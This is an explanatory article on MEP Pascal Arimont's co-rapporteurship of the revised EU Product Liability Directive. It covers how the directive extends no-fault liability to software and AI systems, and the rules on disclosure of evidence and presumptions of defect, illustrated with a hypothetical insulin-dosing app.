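# Pascal Arimont on extending EU product liability to software and AI

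## Who Pascal Arimont is and how the revised directive became law

Pascal Arimont, born in Malmedy in 1974, is a Belgian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. He belongs to the Christian Social Party (CSP), a party of Belgium's German-speaking minority, and to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group, the largest in the Parliament. In 2023 and 2024 he was one of two members who steered the revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, through Parliament. The directive makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the producers were not careless. It expressly covers software and AI systems and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

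Arimont represents Belgium's German speakers, some 80,000 people near the eastern border who form their own electoral college and elect one member of the European Parliament. From 1998 to 2002 he was an assistant to Mathieu Grosch, who had held the seat since 1994. He later sat on the Liège provincial council and then, from 2009, in the parliament of the German-speaking Community, where he led the CSP group. When Grosch chose not to stand again in 2014, Arimont won the seat, and he was re-elected in 2019 and 2024. He is still in office and has been a member of the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) since 2021. On 3 December 2026 BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster, covered an event on skilled trades that he had helped to organise in Parliament. According to its report, *Pascal Arimont wirbt im EU-Parlament für mehr Anerkennung des Handwerks* (2026), he stressed the importance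 of small and medium-sized firms to the economy.

### The 1985 directive and its trouble with software

The EU's first product liability law was Council Directive 85/374/EEC, adopted in 1985. Under ordinary fault-based liability, a victim has to show that someone acted wrongfully or carelessly, which is hard to show from outside the factory. The 1985 directive removed that requirement. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

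If a pressure cooker's lid flies off and burns the cook, she has to show that the cooker was less safe than people can rightly expect, that she suffered burns, and that the faulty lid caused them. She does not have to find out who made the mistake, and the producer is liable even if it proves that everyone in the factory took care. Lawyers call this no-fault liability. The usual reasoning is that the producer can control the risk and spread its cost across the price of every cooker sold, while the cook can do neither. EU legislators still hold to that reasoning. In the recitals (the introductory reasons) of the revised directive, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), they call liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production.

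Software fitted this scheme badly. The drafters of 1985 had physical goods in mind and defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. It was uncertain whether this covered an app that a user downloads or a program that runs on a distant server. A producer could also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. That rule is sensible for a pressure cooker but awkward for a program that its maker keeps changing for years through updates. The cook can show her broken lid to an expert, but a person harmed by a program may have nothing comparable to show, because the faulty logic is in code that the company holds. The recitals of the revised directive acknowledge the legal uncertainty over the word "product" and the difficulty of gathering evidence as technology grows more complex.

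On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which alone can normally propose EU laws, proposed treating software, including AI systems, as a product, counting missing security updates as a possible defect, and making claims easier to prove in some cases. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault-based claims. In January 2023 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil-society groups, backed the inclusion of AI under no-fault rules. Arimont had no formal role in the legislation until a week later. The idea of making software companies liable without fault was therefore not his, and any influence he had would be in the conditions and limits that Parliament attached to it.

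### Two co-rapporteurs for one bill

A rapporteur is the member who drafts Parliament's position on a bill. The rapporteur writes a first set of amendments, finds a majority for them among the political groups, and then speaks for Parliament in the negotiations with the national governments. The other groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate the text on their behalf, and the committee can vote down any line of the rapporteur's draft.

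Product liability touches both civil law and consumer protection, so Parliament used a joint procedure in which two committees work and vote as one. JURI appointed Arimont, and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) appointed Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group. Parliament's file dates both appointments to 31 January 2023. Both men's names appear on the drafts from then on, and readers can't tell from the drafts which of them wrote a given sentence.

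The co-rapporteurs set out their reasoning in the explanatory statement at the end of the European Parliament's committee report (2023). This statement is closer to their own views than the other documents are, because Parliament's rules leave it to the rapporteurs and members do not vote on it. The amendments in the same report came out of bargaining with other groups and can conflict with the statement. For example, the co-rapporteurs saw no need to compensate people for lost data under this law, but the committees voted for such compensation anyway.

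### From the committee to the Official Journal

The joint committee discussed the bill in March, April and June 2023. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, a page in a database of Parliament's records, lists 387 amendments from May 2023. The political groups addressed their main disagreements in seven compromise amendments. On 9 October 2023 the committees adopted all seven and approved the full report by 33 votes to 2, with no abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability MEPs adopt their position*. Support ranged from The Left to the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. Eugen Jurzyca, of the conservative ECR group, and the unaffiliated Miroslav Radačovský voted against. The European Parliament's committee minutes (2023) also record a unanimous vote, with 27 in favour, to open negotiations with the Council, which represents the national governments.

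Jurzyca and his ECR colleague Kosma Złotowski, both shadow rapporteurs on the bill, attached a minority position to the report. They argued that the 1985 directive had largely worked well and should be changed only where there was good reason, and that the Commission's impact assessment did not make clear the size of the problem or estimate the net effect of the solution. They also feared that the new rules on proof and loose definitions of damage would raise costs for companies and consumers. The committees partly addressed the complaint about missing numbers by asking that the Commission's later reviews of the law report its cost to companies as a share of their operating costs, and its net benefit to consumers. That evidence would come only years after the law had taken effect, too late to inform the decision to adopt it.

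The full Parliament confirmed the negotiating mandate on 16 October 2023. The Council had settled its own position in June, so the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, could begin. The negotiators compromised, for example, on how long victims whose symptoms take years to emerge should keep the right to compensation. The Commission had proposed 15 years, the Council wanted 20 and the committees 30, and the negotiators settled on 25.

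They reached an informal overall deal on 14 December 2023, which each side still had to approve. The governments' ambassadors approved it in January 2024. Parliament's JURI and IMCO committees followed on 22 February by 40 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). IEU Monitoring's *EU Parliament Agenda on 11 March 2024* (2024) listed the bill for that evening's sitting, and the full Parliament adopted the deal the next day by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. ECR members from at least eight countries were among those who abstained.

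Seven months then passed before the Council could act, because Parliament had voted on a text that its lawyer-linguists, who check that all the language versions agree, had not yet finished revising. The new Parliament, elected in June 2024, approved the corrected wording on 17 September. The Council approved the directive on 10 October, the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 23 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November 2024, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0302/COD COM (2022) 495*.

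### The balance between victims and firms

Arimont described the law in much the same terms throughout. After the committee vote in October 2023, he said it aimed at "striking the right balance" between remaining effective for people injured by defective products and giving companies legal certainty in a fast-changing market. He repeated this almost word for word in December, in the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. By the final vote he was calling it a "careful balance", in EPP Group's *Protect consumers from flawed and broken products* (2024). He put it more practically to his home audience. BRF reported after the committee vote that, as negotiator, he had thought it important to weigh consumer protection against what manufacturers could actually carry out.

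Press quotations of this sort show which two groups Arimont wanted to be seen serving. They reveal very little about how he would balance the two groups' interests, since almost any liability law could be described the same way. The explanatory statement is more useful. In a passage headed "Fair allocation of risk", Arimont and Botoş wrote that common rules should strengthen consumer protection across the EU while giving companies certainty "without overburdening them". They warned that a law that went too far could lead to fewer innovative products in Europe, higher prices and less choice.

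In this argument, liability is a cost of production. If it rises too much, companies pass it on or keep products off the European market, and consumers as a group end up worse off, including the great majority who are never injured. The obvious reply is that when a company escapes liability, the injured person bears the cost and cannot spread it over thousands of sales. That was the original case for no-fault liability. In making it, the legislators of 1985 also spoke of a fair apportionment of risk, which they saw as a reason to move the risk onto producers. Arimont and Botoş accepted that move but also used the idea of fairness to argue for limiting it.

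Arimont stressed the continuity. In the version of his October 2023 statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*, he said that the revised directive, "like its predecessor", aims to strike a balance. How far the limit should reach depends largely on how strongly liability discourages companies from bringing out new products. The co-rapporteurs gave no figures on this, so the minority's complaint about thin evidence applies to their worries about innovation as much as to the Commission's case for reform.

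By the time of the final vote, Arimont was stressing both sides of the balance. He said in a statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring that companies would have to answer for faulty programs and AI systems, but that the law also protected innovation by "digital sector start-ups". His EPP colleague Andreas Schwab, who negotiated for the group in IMCO, argued more bluntly that producers' burden of proof had to stay within reasonable limits because they were already liable without fault.

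The committee report also lists 28 bodies that gave the rapporteur input on the draft. Of these, 22 are companies or business associations. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, eBay, the insurer Zurich, two insurance federations, the appliance makers Miele and Vorwerk, and several associations of software firms. Seven of the 22 are German. Three more are the governments of France, Germany and Belgium. The other three work on behalf of consumers or patients. They are BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, the French association Mieux Prescrire, which publishes independent information on medicines, and a Romanian consumer protection authority.

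Business interests clearly outnumbered the others, which is common for EU product legislation, although one submission from BEUC represents dozens of national organisations. The list is voluntary and gives only names, not what each body asked for or how much time it got. It cannot show that Google or the insurers shaped a particular amendment, because that would require comparing their requests with the text.

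### National laws in December 2026

A directive sets a result that each EU member state must achieve by passing its own law. For the revised directive, they must do so by 9 December 2026. On the matters the directive covers, national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than its text, but member states still decide how courts calculate compensation.

Belgium, Arimont's country, faces the same deadline as the other 26 member states. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its final vote on the government's bill for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that week, according to a press release of 9 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By the start of December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, had told readers of a German Apple news site that the new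 rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and that consumers would be able to claim for lost data.

Austria is late in turning the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the draft law was open for public comment until 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, warned other small Austrian firms that they would be liable for their apps from 9 December, just as the maker of a kettle already is. That date is less firm for Austria, because a directive that a state has not yet turned into national law does not by itself place duties on private companies. An injured Austrian therefore could not sue an app maker on the directive alone, but courts would have to interpret the existing Austrian statute in line with the directive as far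 as the statute's wording allows.

Even where the new law is ready, the 1985 directive will still cover products that reached the market before the changeover. Producers normally remain liable for ten years after a product reaches the market, so courts will be applying both sets of rules until the mid-2030s.

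## Software and AI systems as products

"Software, apps and AI will also be included within the scope of the law," Arimont said in the EPP Group's press release on the final vote in March 2024. He had told BRF the same about the draft five months earlier. The law's text supports this claim well, with one large uncertainty about the answers and recommendations that AI systems produce. The text gives much less support to his assurance about start-ups, in the statement that IEU Monitoring reproduced, because the negotiations reduced the committees' plan to protect small software firms to a rule about contracts between companies.

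### What counts as a product, and who made it

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) keeps the 1985 definition of a product and adds software by name, regardless of how the software reaches the user. An app that calculates how much insulin a diabetic should inject is a product whether the calculation runs on her phone, on the company's server or through a monthly subscription.

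It was unclear whether downloaded apps counted as products under the 1985 directive. The European Parliament's research briefing of May 2023 cites the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, which pointed out that the same software did count if it came on a disc or flash drive. The briefing also cites legal scholars, Koch and colleagues, who thought the directive already covered software installed on a device. They observed that electricity counted as a product, so perhaps a product did not have to be tangible. But they saw a possible gap for apps bought separately from any device.

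The law does not cover source code, the text that programmers write. The recitals class it as information, like the contents of an e-book, because software causes damage when a machine runs it. A textbook author who prints the code for an insulin calculator is therefore not a manufacturer, but a company that turns the same code into a working app is a manufacturer.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. The recitals expressly include the "provider" of an AI system, which under the EU's AI Act broadly means whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells another firm's diagnostic model under its own brand cannot avoid an injured patient's claim by referring the patient to the firm that built the model. The patient can also sue the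 builder as the maker of a defective component, and can claim the full amount from either company. The builder is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received.

In the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the committees also proposed treating "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems, as manufacturers when they substantially modify software. The final recital leaves deployers out, but Article 8 has much the same effect because it applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

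### The dispute over standalone software

The Commission's proposal already covered standalone software, so the committee argued about whether to remove it. In May 2023 Jurzyca and Złotowski, the two ECR shadow rapporteurs, proposed a recital under which liability would not apply to damage from open-source software, standalone software or "new innovative software". They said they wanted to protect innovation. The amendment appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* and *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Courts would have struggled to apply the last category, because nearly every program is new when it is released and its maker will usually describe it as innovative.

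Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a shadow rapporteur for the centre-left S&D group, wanted the opposite. Her amendment, in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2022/0302(COD)*, expressly covered "stand alone software and any kind of software", however the customer received it. The committees dropped the words "stand alone", but their recital still covers software "irrespective of the mode of supply".

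The S&D group says it overcame right-wing resistance on this point, and it has compared a smart fire alarm with a faulty computer program. If a bug keeps the alarm silent, the household can claim against the alarm's maker. If the household had instead bought a separate program to monitor the same smoke sensors, and it failed because of the same bug, the ECR amendment would have left them with no claim against the program's maker under this law.

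Industry bodies objected to the wider scope throughout. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that software should not count as a product because it changes over time and has never caused physical harm in itself. The changes over time are a real difficulty, which the legislators tried to solve with the rules on updates. The claim about harm depends heavily on the words "in itself", since an insulin app can harm a patient who injects the dose it recommends. DigitalEurope, another trade association, said that the old rules had coped with decades of technical change and that very few lawsuits over AI were under way. The shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence that victims have an adequate remedy, because people rarely sue when they doubt that the law covers their case.

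On the day of the committee vote, DOT Europe (2023), which represents online and technology companies, acknowledged several improvements to the proposal but still had reservations about standalone software.

Arimont's own opening position on standalone software is not established. The briefing's summary of the draft report he and Botoş presented on 5 April 2023 mentions no change on this point, but it covers only some of their amendments. According to the summary, the co-rapporteurs tried to narrow software makers' liability in two other ways. They wanted a cybersecurity weakness to count as a defect only if the product failed to meet a mandatory security requirement, and they wanted to limit liability for missing updates to the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter.

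Both ideas match requests from industry. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, had asked for the first, and BSA, an association of software companies, had suggested the second. Neither group necessarily persuaded Arimont, because the five-year period came from the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law. Anyone trying to align the two laws could have copied it. Still, the match with industry's requests makes him an unlikely source of the push for broad software liability.

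The final text contains neither limit. The committees kept the one on cybersecurity in their version of the recital, but the final text puts "for example" before the reference to security requirements, so a court can also find a product defective because of a weakness that breaks no specific rule. The final article on missing updates has no five-year limit.

### Updates and the manufacturer's control

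The 1985 defence for defects that probably arose after the product went on sale survives, but under Article 11 a manufacturer loses it if the product is still within its control and the defect comes from any of these:

- software, including an update or upgrade;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a digital service on which the product relies, such as live traffic data in a navigation system;
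- a substantial modification of the product.

Control is defined broadly. A manufacturer has it when it supplies software itself, agrees to someone else supplying it, or merely has the ability to send updates. In one example from the recitals, a company advertises a smart television as including a video app, which the buyer must download from another firm's website. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker. The television maker would not be liable just because the television could technically run the app or because the company had recommended certain brands.

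Suppose the insulin app is sound when the company releases it in January, but an update in March introduces an error. The company can't defend itself by pointing to the January version. If it leaves a known security hole open and a hacker uses it to alter the doses, the company is still liable, and a court may not reduce the compensation because of the hacker's part in the harm. If the company did supply a fix and the patient carelessly failed to install it, the court may reduce or refuse her compensation. The directive does not oblige companies to issue updates, but if a product becomes unsafe without them, the company may have to pay for the harm.

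On updates, the final text is stricter than the version the European Parliament's committees adopted. The committees' recital said a product stayed within the manufacturer's control "in so far as the manufacturer decides to supply" updates. A company that had decided to end support could have argued that this also ended its control, and therefore its liability for missing updates. Parliament and the Council based the final rule on the ability to supply updates, so a company that merely chooses to stop cannot use that argument.

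Industry got part of what it wanted on time limits. Project DISCO's *Product Liability Directive*, an article on a site that the CCIA runs, argued that updates should not restart the liability period. Under the final text, only a substantial modification, not an ordinary update, starts a new ten-year period, because the law then treats the result as a new product. Where safety legislation has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard or increase or change the existing one.

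### Systems that keep learning

Some AI systems keep changing without an update. An insulin app, for example, might adjust its advice to each patient's readings and, after six months, begin to recommend doses that its makers never tested. When a court decides whether such a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. People are entitled to expect a design that prevents dangerous behaviour, so makers cannot excuse such behaviour by arguing that the system learned it on its own.

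The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is the clearest statement on AI in the law, but Arimont's committee cannot take credit for it, because the sentence was in neither the Commission's version of the recital nor the committees'. Recitals guide judges but do not create rules by themselves, and the patient must still establish that the app was defective.

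The company also has a defence that is in tension with the recital. It can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Showing that the company itself did not know about the defect is not enough. If a learning system stays under its maker's control for years, the defence should become harder to use as researchers learn more about how such systems fail. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

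If learning changes a system enough to meet the test for a substantial modification, the law treats the system as a new product supplied on the date of the change, and a new ten-year period begins. A company may avoid this if it foresaw the change in its original risk assessment. It therefore has a reason to write the assessment broadly, but a broad assessment would also be evidence that it knew of the danger.

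The committees wanted to soften the rules for programmers whose low-risk software ends up in a high-risk product, such as a general-purpose program inside a life-support machine. Judges would have had to consider what the programmer originally intended. The committees also wrote that the risk from software depends on how "essential" it is to the product, a test that Project DISCO had also advocated. The final recitals omit both passages. The programmer can still use the ordinary defence that the fault lay in the machine's design.

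### Open-source software

Anyone may read, use, change and pass on the code of free and open-source software. Volunteers write much of it, and they have no sales over which to spread the cost of a claim. The Commission had exempted non-commercial open-source software only in a recital. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *EU legislative update on the new product liability directive* (2023) reported that the committees moved the exemption into the binding articles. It became Article 2(2) of the final law.

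The exemption depends on whether someone supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Contributing code to a project is not enough, and neither is posting it on a public repository, unless that is part of a business. The committees would also have let developers charge for updates to recover their actual costs. The final recitals omit that allowance but include a general presumption in favour of non-profit organisations.

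If a car maker builds a volunteer's free program into its braking system and the program fails, the injured driver can sue the car maker but not the volunteer. The exemption therefore moves responsibility to the business that chose to use the code. The driver may be no worse off, provided that such a business exists and can pay. The exemption's reach is less clear when a large company gives an AI model away to attract customers to its paid services. The law covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, so an open licence would not be enough to exempt the model.

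### What remained for small software firms

The committees' other proposed limit, which would have done more for start-ups, was to exempt small software firms where another company was liable for the same damage, as Inside Global Tech also reported. They proposed a recital about avoiding disproportionate costs for small businesses and start-ups. The exemption and the recital's wording were later dropped.

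Article 12(2) replaced the exemption with a limit on claims between companies. Suppose a firm with 15 employees writes a defective program that a manufacturer builds into its robot lawnmower, and the mower injures a child. The family can sue either company. If the manufacturer pays, it can normally recover some or all of the money from the software firm. It loses that right only if it agreed in the contract to give it up and the software firm was small when it put the program on the market. Small broadly means having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large technology group can't qualify through a small subsidiary.

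The rule's main merit is that the contract does not change the family's rights. The start-up gains only modestly, since it must first persuade a larger customer to accept the risk. According to the recitals, companies in some member states already made such agreements. A start-up that sells its app directly to the public gets nothing from Article 12(2), because there is no other manufacturer to waive a claim against it. Arimont's claim that the law protects digital start-ups is therefore true only of some suppliers to other businesses, and of those who give software away outside any business.

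Small firms remain liable but may be unable to pay compensation. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, had proposed compulsory insurance or compensation funds. The final directive does not require insurance. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, and the Commission must report on whether product liability insurance is available.

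### Chatbots and social media

The law most clearly covers AI systems that control machines. If a car crashes because its AI system failed to brake, the software caused the harm by malfunctioning. The law is harder to apply to systems that harm people through the information they give, because the recitals also provide that information is not a product.

The Court of Justice of the EU made a similar distinction under the old directive in the 2021 *Krone* case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the mistake was in the advice, not in the paper as an object.

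If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would probably rely on this ruling and argue that the answer was mere information. The injured user could reply that a journalist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the product itself generated the chatbot's answer as it ran. The user seems to have the better argument, at least for software that people buy to get safety-critical answers. The insulin app also only displays a number, and if that number were mere information, the law would not cover some of the most dangerous standalone software. The case of a general chatbot is less clear, since people may be entitled to expect less from it. A notice that it can make mistakes would not be enough to protect the provider from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

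The law does not cover posts and videos on social media, which are content, but the program that chooses which ones to show is software. A teenager who became ill after months of harmful recommendations would have to base her claim on the program's design. Her illness would have to be medically recognised, and she would have to separate the effect of the program's choices from the effect of the videos.

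## Proving a defect in complex technology

The revised directive still requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Someone hurt by an AI system may be unable to prove all this alone, so the law gives them access to the company's evidence and in some cases lets the court presume what they cannot prove. In their explanatory statement to the European Parliament's committee report, Arimont and Botoş agreed that injured people and manufacturers could share the burden of proof more fairly, but opposed "a general reversal of the burden of proof".

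Under a general reversal of the burden of proof, anyone injured could sue and the company would have to prove that its product was safe. The co-rapporteurs preferred two narrower measures. Courts could order a company to disclose evidence essential to the claimant's case if disclosure was necessary and proportionate, with special protection for confidential information and trade secrets. Courts could also ease the claimant's burden of proof case by case, where it was "highly likely" that the product was defective and that the defect had caused the damage. The committees adopted a much lower threshold, and the final law set one between the two.

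### Getting evidence from the company

Suppose a diabetic patient injects 12 units of insulin on the advice of an AI dosing app, when her doctor would have recommended about 4. Her blood sugar falls dangerously low and she spends three days in hospital. Her medical records prove the damage, but she can't explain why the app recommended 12. The company's engineers may not be able to either, because the app's machine-learning model produced the number from patterns in data, not from a rule that someone wrote.

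She would rely on Articles 9 and 10 of the revised *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A screenshot of the recommendation, her glucose readings and a letter from her doctor would probably be enough. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as the app's record of her readings, its test results and complaints from other patients. It may also have to compile what it has into new documents, such as a table of every dose the app recommended to her that month. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

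Disclosure to the patient must be necessary and proportionate, and under the recitals, courts should prevent unfocused searches. A court can order disclosure of trade secrets, but it must consider the company's interest in keeping them secret. A judge can limit access to documents and hearings to a small number of people, or release documents with parts blacked out, and can keep these protections in place after the trial. Much depends on how judges use these powers, since a file with its technical details blacked out would be of little use to the patient's expert.

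The company can also ask for evidence if it shows that it needs the material to counter the claim. In this case it might want the patient's glucose meter data and her notes on meals and exercise, because a missed meal can also cause low blood sugar. Disclosure by the claimant is Parliament's clearest addition to the rules on proof. It appears only in Parliament's column of the four-column table comparing the three institutions' versions, which the Council of the EU circulated in October 2023. In their statement, Arimont and Botoş described disclosure only as a help to claimants, so it is uncertain whether either of them, or another member, proposed extending it to defendants.

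The final law goes further than Parliament did on the company's duty to disclose evidence. The committees wrote that courts "may" order disclosure, whereas the Council's version, which became law, requires the defendant to disclose once the claimant has met the conditions. The law also covers evidence that is merely relevant, while the co-rapporteurs had spoken of evidence the claimant needed to prove her case.

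These rights, however, begin only once a case is before a court, and national law decides whether anyone can obtain evidence earlier. In a country that doesn't allow this, the patient would have to take on the cost and risk of suing before she saw the company's test results.

### When a court must presume a defect

A presumption is a fact that the court takes as proved unless the defendant rebuts it. Under Article 10(2), the court must presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

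- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a justified request from the patient;
- the patient shows that the app breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

A company could gain by hiding damaging test results if courts did not presume a defect when it refused to disclose evidence. The directive contains no matching presumption against a patient who withholds evidence, and it leaves any further sanctions to national law.

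The presumption for broken safety rules also covers missing records. If the law requires the app to log how it operates and it keeps no log, the court presumes the app was defective. But the broken rule has to be relevant to the injury, so a breach of a rule on waste packaging would not help a patient who had received the wrong dose.

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use as an example of obvious malfunction. An app that recommended 400 units to someone who usually takes 4 would be comparable. A recommendation of 12 is harder to classify, because some patients need that much. The committees would have limited the presumption for obvious malfunctions to normal use "as intended by the manufacturer" or ordinary circumstances, which might have encouraged companies to describe the intended use narrowly. The final wording extends to lawful behaviour that a company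 can readily predict, so a patient who enters a reading a few minutes late could probably still rely on the presumption.

If the company recalled the app after the accident, the court would consider the recall but would not have to presume a defect. The committees' recital had ruled out an automatic presumption only for "voluntary" interventions, which left room to argue that a recall ordered by a public authority should count for more. The final recital treats voluntary and ordered interventions alike.

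All three situations concern only whether the product is defective. Under a separate presumption in Article 10(3), the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin, so the patient would have a strong case for this presumption. Victims of newer kinds of AI system may find it harder to establish, because under the recitals courts should rely primarily on similar cases, and there may be none. Claimants must still prove the damage itself, since no rule presumes it.

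### The presumption for complex cases

Now suppose that the company discloses everything, that the app complies with every safety rule and that 12 units is not an absurd dose. The patient's expert studies the model for weeks and still can't tell why it produced that number. Article 10(4) is meant for this situation. It requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

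- despite the disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity;
- the claimant demonstrates that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

A claimant in an AI case should often be able to show excessive difficulty. The recitals list machine learning as a sign of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to give arguments for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. She also does not have to describe the model's particular features or explain how they make her case harder, since that would require knowledge she lacks.

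She does need evidence that the app was probably unsafe. Her expert could enter the same readings a hundred times and check whether the recommended doses vary widely, or compare the app's advice with what several doctors would prescribe. Complaints from other patients would also help. Falling ill after using the app would not be enough, since people can also fall ill after following sound advice.

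The company may then contest every element. It might argue that the disclosed test results gave her enough to prove the defect in the normal way. It might show that she typed in the wrong reading, or that independent specialists would also have recommended 12 units for the numbers she entered. The directive allows defendants to rebut each of its presumptions but does not specify how strong their evidence must be.

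### From "highly likely" to "possible" to "likely"

The threshold for this last presumption changed more than any other part of the rules on proof. In 2022 the Commission proposed requiring the claimant to show that a defect was "likely" or was a "likely" cause of the damage. The claimant would also have had to show that the product had contributed to the damage. In June 2023 the Council kept "likely" but dropped the requirement about contribution. It also added "in particular" before the reference to complexity, so that courts could consider other sources of difficulty.

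The committees went much further in October. In their version, the claimant had to establish only that it was "possible" that the product had contributed to the damage, and "possible" that it was defective or that the defect was a cause. The final article is close to the Council's version, but it keeps Parliament's condition that the difficulties must persist "despite the disclosure of evidence". The Commission had put that idea in a recital, and the committees moved it into the article.

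The co-rapporteurs' "highly likely" therefore appears in the same document as amendments that ask only for "possible". The statement may reflect an earlier stage of the text. According to the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2023), the minutes of the joint meeting, the committees considered the co-rapporteurs' draft on 26 April 2023, more than five months before they voted on the text that the groups had negotiated. The difference also led to an error in at least one report of the vote. Agence Europe wrote that defendants would have to prove it "highly probable" that their product was defective, but the text the committees adopted placed this task on the claimant and set a much lower threshold.

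Suppose the patient has already shown excessive difficulty and a judge could express the strength of her evidence of a defect as a percentage. The law sets no percentages, but the figures below illustrate how much the wording matters. They assume that "likely" means more likely than not, a natural reading that the courts have yet to confirm.

| Wording | 30% probable | 60% probable | 90% probable |
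|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" (committees) | Met | Met | Met |
| "Likely" (Commission, Council and final law) | Not met | Met | Met |
| "Highly likely" (co-rapporteurs' statement) | Not met | Probably not met | Probably met |

At a 30% chance of a defect, the patient would have got the presumption only under the committees' text, and the company would have had to disprove a defect that probably did not exist. At 90%, the wording hardly matters, and she might not need a presumption at all. The final law helps her most at around 60%, which would meet the standard in Article 10(4) but not the usual standard of proof in national law. According to the recitals, the usual standard "often calls for a high degree of probability", and applying it in such cases would undermine the right to compensation.

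The main weakness of the co-rapporteurs' formula is that a presumption available only when a defect is "highly likely" would give the patient almost nothing in a country that normally demands a high degree of probability. Taken literally, their threshold would have undone most of the help they said they wanted to give in complex cases. They may have meant something looser, since they wrote of cases where a court could "plausibly" presume that a defect was highly likely, and explanatory statements are drafted less precisely than articles. The final threshold has a similar limitation in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so "likely" may add little to the ordinary rule.

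The outcome is closer to Arimont's stated position than the committees' text was, but crediting him with the change would be a mistake. The Commission had proposed "likely" before he had any role in the bill, and the governments had endorsed it months before the trilogue began. In the trilogue he represented Parliament, which had asked for "possible". He may have been glad to give that up, or he may have traded it for something else. The talks took place behind closed doors, and the published texts don't show which. Others also shaped the wording. A Council of the EU working document of 8 December 2023 shows that the Commission drafted compromise recitals for the two sides to consider.

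The documents show a limit to Arimont's influence inside Parliament. He and Botoş either failed to persuade the other groups to accept "highly likely" or dropped it to get a majority. Arimont then voted for the report with "possible" in it. Because he was voting on the whole report, his vote is poor evidence of what he thought of that one word, and the signed statement is a better guide to his view.

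### Does the company now carry the burden?

In their minority position, Jurzyca and Złotowski of the ECR group called the new rules on proof a "reversal of the burden of proof" that could harm legal certainty. DOT Europe also objected that the rules would reverse the burden in practice.

There is a good argument for this complaint. Many AI products will count as complex, so the condition about excessive difficulty may exclude few claims. Once the court presumes a defect, the company has to show that a model it may not fully understand was safe enough, and it can fail because of the same uncertainty that kept the patient from proving her case.

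The problem grows if the court presumes both the defect and the causal link. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the patient's collapse. The chance that a defect caused the collapse is then only 36%. If the court considered each question separately, the company could have to pay even though a defect probably did not cause the collapse. A court could avoid this by asking whether both are likely to be true together, which the wording of Article 10(4) seems to allow.

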